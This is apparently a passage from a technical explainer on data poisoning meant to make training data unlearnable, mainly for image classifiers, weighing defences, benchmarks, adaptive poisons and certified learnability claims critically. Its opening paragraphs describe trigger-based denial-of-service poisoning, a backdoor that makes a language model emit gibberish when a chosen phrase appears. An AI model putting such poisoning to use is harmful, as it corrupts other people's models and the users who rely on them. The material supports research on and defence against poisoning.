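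ExpShield (2026) covers text generation, where there is no class label for a shortcut to predict. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe it as inserting random tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, to increase the model's errors in generating text. Their text experiment covers only RegText, and they say that extending shortcuts to generative tasks remains difficult. In text generation, chance would mean assigning equal probability to every possible token. With 32,000 tokens, the loss would be ln 32,000, or about 10.4, and the output would be gibberish. None of these results shows an availability attack reducing a large language model to chance, in classification or in generation.

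In trigger-based denial-of-service poisoning, the poisoner adds documents in which a particular phrase is followed by gibberish, so that the trained model produces gibberish when a prompt contains the phrase. This is a backdoor rather than an availability attack, because the model behaves normally on every other prompt. It is also easier to achieve with a small share of the data, because clean documents rarely contain the phrase and so do little to counteract what the model learns about it.

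## Checking that a defence has worked

A defended model can score 85% on clean images for reasons other than the defence. The training set may have held enough clean images to reach 85% without it, or the trainer may have tried twenty settings and kept the one that scored best by chance. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on how they are tested. The same is true of defences. UEraser, for instance, did about nine points better on error-minimising noise in its inventors' test than in Zhu and colleagues'.

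### A test protocol

The trainer needs some trusted images, and ideally a public clean dataset of similar pictures on which to rehearse.

1. Divide the trusted images into one part that may join the training data, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Leave the final part alone until every choice is fixed.
2. Train on the clean public dataset with and without the defence. This gives a realistic upper limit and the accuracy that the defence costs.
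3. Poison the public dataset in several ways and apply the defence to each version. Include error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise, autoregressive noise and a one-pixel shortcut, because a defence that stops one of these often fails on another.
4. Train on the suspect data with and without the defence.
5. Train on the trusted training images alone, using the same network, augmentation and number of weight updates.
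6. Repeat every run with at least three random seeds. Record accuracy after the last pass through the data as well as the best accuracy, overall and for each class.

A separate final test matters because the best of many scores tends to overstate the true accuracy. Suppose a trainer compares twenty settings on the same 200 images, and every setting has a true accuracy of 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 66%. Scores on the same images share some of their errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

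Picking the best pass through the data has the same effect. It can also hide a late collapse in accuracy, like the one that random class-wise noise causes. The accuracy after the last pass is probably what a trainer with no trusted images would get.

A single run can be badly misleading. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested UEraser three times on CIFAR-10 images with linearly separable patches. Accuracy averaged 85.93% with a ResNet-18 (standard deviation 2.46 points) and 56.31% with a VGG19 (standard deviation 40.31 points). With the VGG19, the defence must have worked well in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

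### Training on the clean images alone

Step 5 is the easiest to forget. The table uses results from earlier CIFAR-10 experiments with 40,000 poisoned images and 10,000 clean ones. The apparent gain compares the final score with the score when every image is poisoned, while the real gain compares it with the score from training on the 10,000 clean images alone.

| What the trainer did | All poisoned, no defence | Final score | Clean images alone | Apparent gain | Real gain |
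|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added clean images to error-maximising noise (Fowl) | 6.25% | 88.23% | 87.90% | 82.0 | 0.3 |
| Added clean images to error-minimising noise (Huang) | 19.93% | 86.85% | 84.30% | 66.9 | 2.6 |
| Added clean images and trained adversarially on error-minimising noise (Fu) | 13.20% | 91.14% | 83.37% | 77.9 | 7.8 |

Without the clean-only run for comparison, the first row looks like the best of the three defences, although the poisoned images contributed almost nothing to its result. Only adversarial training benefited much from them.

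A model can reach fairly high test accuracy even when very little of its training data is clean. Wang, Zhu and Gao poisoned 95% of CIFAR-10 with their three kinds of noise, leaving only 2,500 clean training images, and used ordinary supervised training with no defence. Test accuracy was still between 75.6% and 84.2%. If a model reaches 80% after such a mixture has been purified, the purifier may have had no effect.

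### What APBench compared

Defences can be compared fairly only under the same training conditions. In *APBench*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested nine poisons for supervised training against eight defences and four common augmentations. They published a journal version in 2024, but the figures below come from the August 2023 preprint. Qin and colleagues poisoned every CIFAR-10 image and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes.

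| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | JPEG | AVATAR | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.19% | 76.85% | 83.57% | 82.10% | 92.17% |
| Error-minimising | 20.78% | 82.51% | 80.72% | 75.62% | 93.61% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47% | 77.46% | 85.44% | 82.42% | 92.43% |
| Error-minimising, fixed surrogate | 70.38% | 81.49% | 85.21% | 85.94% | 88.44% |
| Neural tangent | 22.76% | 69.70% | 68.72% | 86.22% | 86.78% |
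| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 6.27% | 79.92% | 84.08% | 87.75% | 79.05% |
| Linearly separable patches | 13.06% | 81.38% | 80.14% | 76.90% | 92.83% |
| Autoregressive | 11.74% | 81.15% | 84.75% | 88.60% | 90.12% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.69% | 14.95% | 78.48% | 66.16% | 77.99% |

UEraser gives the highest accuracy on seven of the nine poisons and at least 77% on all of them. JPEG compression beats adversarial training on six, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Ordinary augmentations mostly fail, but CutMix raised accuracy on the one-pixel shortcut to 64.72%, so Qin and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe such augmentations as ineffective against every poison.

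Qin and Gao also invented UEraser, and inventors tend to get better results from their own methods than others do. Zhu and colleagues measured 47.46% for UEraser on error-maximising noise, against Qin and Gao's 79.05%. AVATAR reached 90.95% on error-minimising noise in its inventors' tests, but 75.62% in Qin and Gao's. Neither group of inventors necessarily did anything wrong, since they may simply know how to tune their own method, but a new user should expect something closer to the lower figure.

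The defences also did much worse on larger photographs. On a 100-class ImageNet subset poisoned with error-minimising noise, UEraser reached 44.07% test accuracy and JPEG reached 31.73%. With linearly separable patches as the poison, JPEG reached 36.83%, slightly less than with no defence. Qin and colleagues conclude that existing poisons do not adequately protect privacy, but their CIFAR-10 results support this better than their ImageNet results do.

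### Poisoners who know the defence

UEraser and AVATAR are newer than all nine poisons in that table, so none of the poisoners could have prepared for them. In an adaptive test, the poisoner knows the defence and designs the noise to survive it. For error-minimising noise, this means replacing the usual objective with

min over θ and δ of the average of L(f(D(x + δ); θ), y),

where D is the defence applied to each image. If D is random, the poisoner averages over several draws. If it includes a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG, the poisoner substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the noise.

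The trainer can adapt too, and acts after the poisoner. Yu and Sakuma distinguish trainers who don't suspect poisoning, trainers who suspect it but don't know the method, and trainers who design a countermeasure for that method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that claims of protection most often fail when the trainer knows about the protection. A defence that stops older poisons may therefore fail against a poison designed to beat it, and a poison tested only against older defences may fail against a new one.

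### Noise spread across all frequencies

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, began with a simple defence, a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from an image. On CIFAR-10, filtering raised accuracy with linearly separable patches from 13.54% to 54.16%. They designed a poison to survive the loss of any range of detail, fine or coarse. At each step of training their noise generator, they

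1. convert the poisoned image into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform;
2. delete a randomly chosen band of them and convert the rest back into an image;
3. adjust the noise to keep the surrogate's loss low on that image.

Another term rewards noise whose energy is spread over many frequencies, and a third part makes the coarse and fine components lead the surrogate to similar predictions. The random deletion matters most, since without it accuracy after low-pass filtering was 57.35%, compared with 10.13% for the full method. The noise is limited to the usual 8/255.

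The June 2026 paper gives these CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18:

| Defence | Clean data | Error-minimising | One-pixel shortcut | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE | 93.29% | 91.42% | 88.95% | 12.23% |
| Two-layer noise with augmentation (Zhu) | 92.76% | 88.01% | 78.83% | 25.07% |
| Orthogonal projection | 90.16% | 65.17% | 87.94% | 10.50% |
| Adversarial training | 84.99% | 84.80% | 11.08% | 10.80% |

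If these results hold up, FUSE defeats all four defences. However, the figures, averaged over five runs, come from its inventors, Cai and colleagues. Their scores for older poisons under orthogonal projection are identical to those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, so Cai and colleagues probably copied them, in which case the table compares results from different set-ups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite FUSE but leave it out of their own comparison.

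The result for adversarial training needs checking most. A clean score of 84.99% is typical of a training radius of 8/255, which would equal the poison budget, so Tao and colleagues' guarantee would apply. Each original image would then be an allowed change to its poisoned version. If the network classifies only about 11% of the original training images correctly, it can't classify more than about 11% of the poisoned ones correctly under every allowed change. Unless the radius was smaller than it seems, adversarial training must have failed to fit the data, which the trainer would notice at once. A replication should report training accuracy on the re-perturbed images to settle this.

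Low-pass filtering and JPEG compression at a quality setting of 10 weaken FUSE, raising accuracy to 54.56%, against 82.24% for clean images treated the same way. Accuracy was still 25.41% at a setting of 50 and came close to chance only at 80 and 90, although Cai and colleagues say it stays near chance over a wide range of quality settings.

Pre-training helps much more. Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images paired with captions. It scored 79.21% before fine-tuning, 86.24% after fine-tuning on FUSE images and 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean ones, so it learned something useful even from the poisoned images.

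### Noise combined with colour shifts

DUNE, the poison that Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, makes two changes to each image. The first adds noise of up to 8/255 that makes surrogate models classify the image as the class three places further along the list, much like class-targeted error-maximising noise. They compute this noise on five saved versions of a surrogate instead of one. The second shifts all the red, green and blue values in the image by a separate amount for each colour, using the same three amounts for every image in a class. Image-similarity scores, rather than the 8/255 bound, limit these colour shifts, so the total change can exceed 8/255.

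Compression removes fine noise and greyscale conversion removes much of a flat colour shift, but each leaves the other perturbation in place. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 28.88% after JPEG compression, 24.96% with adversarial training, 19.55% with UEraser and 10.18% after greyscale conversion. ECLIPSE, a purifier that uses a diffusion model, was the best of the seven defences at 57.49%.

Averaged over defences, DUNE's test accuracy is 23.29% on a ResNet-18 and 22.77% on a VGG19. The 14.95% to 50.82% range in the paper's abstract is the gap between DUNE's average and the averages for 12 older poisons, not DUNE's test accuracy. Averaging over defences makes the poison look more effective than it would be against a trainer with trusted images, who would use them to pick the best defence.

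A trainer who knows about the colour shifts can remove them almost for free. If the poisoner adds Δ to every red value, the average red value also rises by Δ, so

(x + Δ) − mean(x + Δ) = x − mean(x).

Subtracting each image's own average from each colour channel therefore cancels the shift, except in pixels that were clipped at the ends of the scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of normalisation together with JPEG compression against DUNE. It more than doubled accuracy, from 28.88% with JPEG alone to 67.97%. They present the result as evidence of DUNE's strength, because the same treatment gave about 80% on six older poisons.

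DUNE is also weaker on larger photographs against at least one defence. On 100 ImageNet classes, UEraser reached 49.22%.

### Certified learnability

A poisoner who tests a fixed list of defences can't rule out a better one. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, try to give an upper limit on clean accuracy that doesn't depend on how the trainer trains. The limit applies to networks whose weights are close to those of a surrogate. The poisoner computes it as follows:

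1. Train a surrogate on the poisoned data, giving weights θ̂.
2. Make 1,000 copies, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and measure each copy's clean accuracy.
3. Choose a probability q and a radius η, and compute q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. Take the accuracy below which a share q̄ of the copies fall, and add a margin for the limited number of copies.

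The result is the certified (q, η)-learnability. If the centre of the Gaussian noise moves from θ̂ to any point within a distance η, a network drawn at random around the new centre has a clean accuracy no higher than the certified value, with probability at least q. Step 3 allows for the move by using q̄ in place of q. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and η = 0.3, q̄ is Φ(1.28 + 1.2), or about 0.993, so the poisoner uses nearly the highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies to make a claim about 90% of networks.

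Wang, Xue and colleagues also made a poison called PUE by adding random changes to the surrogate's weights while computing error-minimising noise. PUE's certified value on CIFAR-10 was 13.59% at those settings.

The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers 90% of networks whose weights are randomly perturbed, and a trainer doesn't draw weights at random. Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that the certified region is wide enough to contain networks from different training runs. They trained ten networks on PUE and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of 0.01. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so two such networks are only about 33 apart, while noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a network about 830 (0.25 × √11,000,000). But training selects weights that work, and the few good networks in the region can all belong to the 10% that the guarantee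 leaves out.

The certified value also depends on the surrogate. For error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, it was 10.27% with an ordinary surrogate and 15.75% with one trained to tolerate changes to its weights. The lower figure comes from the surrogate that such changes disrupt more easily, so it does not show better protection. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, accept that certified learnability, though meant as an upper limit, may greatly underestimate the accuracy a trainer can achieve.

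In the paper's own tests, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with PUE scored about 10%, but a small vision transformer scored about 75%, close to the 77.57% it reached on clean data. A certificate computed around a ResNet-18's weights does not limit a transformer's accuracy.

### Recovering accuracy by small changes to the weights

Wang, Xue and colleagues also searched directly for good networks near a poisoned one. They fine-tuned the poisoned network on clean images and, whenever its weights moved further than a distance η from their starting values, pulled them back to that distance. Fine-tuning on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimising noise from about 10% to nearly 80% on clean images. A distance of 1, or an average change of about 0.0003 per weight, was enough for most of the recovery.

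The same search shows the gap in the certificate. The ordinary surrogate for error-minimising noise had a certified value of 9.02% at a radius of 1, but fine-tuning it within a distance of 2 raised test accuracy to nearly 60%. Fine-tuning on the test images, which shows what is possible at that distance, gave over 85%. Fine-tuning recovered much less accuracy from the PUE surrogate, which reached 12.98%, or 15.31% when fine-tuned on the test images.

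In May 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment with six poisons. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially as they allowed larger changes, and class-targeted error-maximising noise was among the easiest to undo. This fits the evidence that such noise teaches the network real features under the wrong labels. On 100 ImageNet classes, the one-pixel shortcut and the transferable poison TUE seemed to resist recovery, but they had done little damage. Before recovery, a ResNet-18 trained on them scored 56.86% and 56.16% respectively, against 63.42% after clean training.

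Zhang, Xia and colleagues call this kind of protection shallow because a small change to the weights undoes it. The size of that change is hard to interpret, though, because Ye and colleagues found that poisoned networks end up with smaller weights, so a change of a given size is relatively larger for them than for a clean network. Recovering test accuracy by fine-tuning on clean images also doesn't prove that the poisoned network had already learned the task, because the network learns from those images too. Applying the same limited fine-tuning to a network with random weights would separate the two explanations.

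The comparison in step 5 matters more to a trainer. Fowl and colleagues trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images and got slightly higher accuracy than the recovery experiment did with up to 5,000. The trainer should therefore keep the poisoned model only if fine-tuning it on the clean images beats training from scratch on them.
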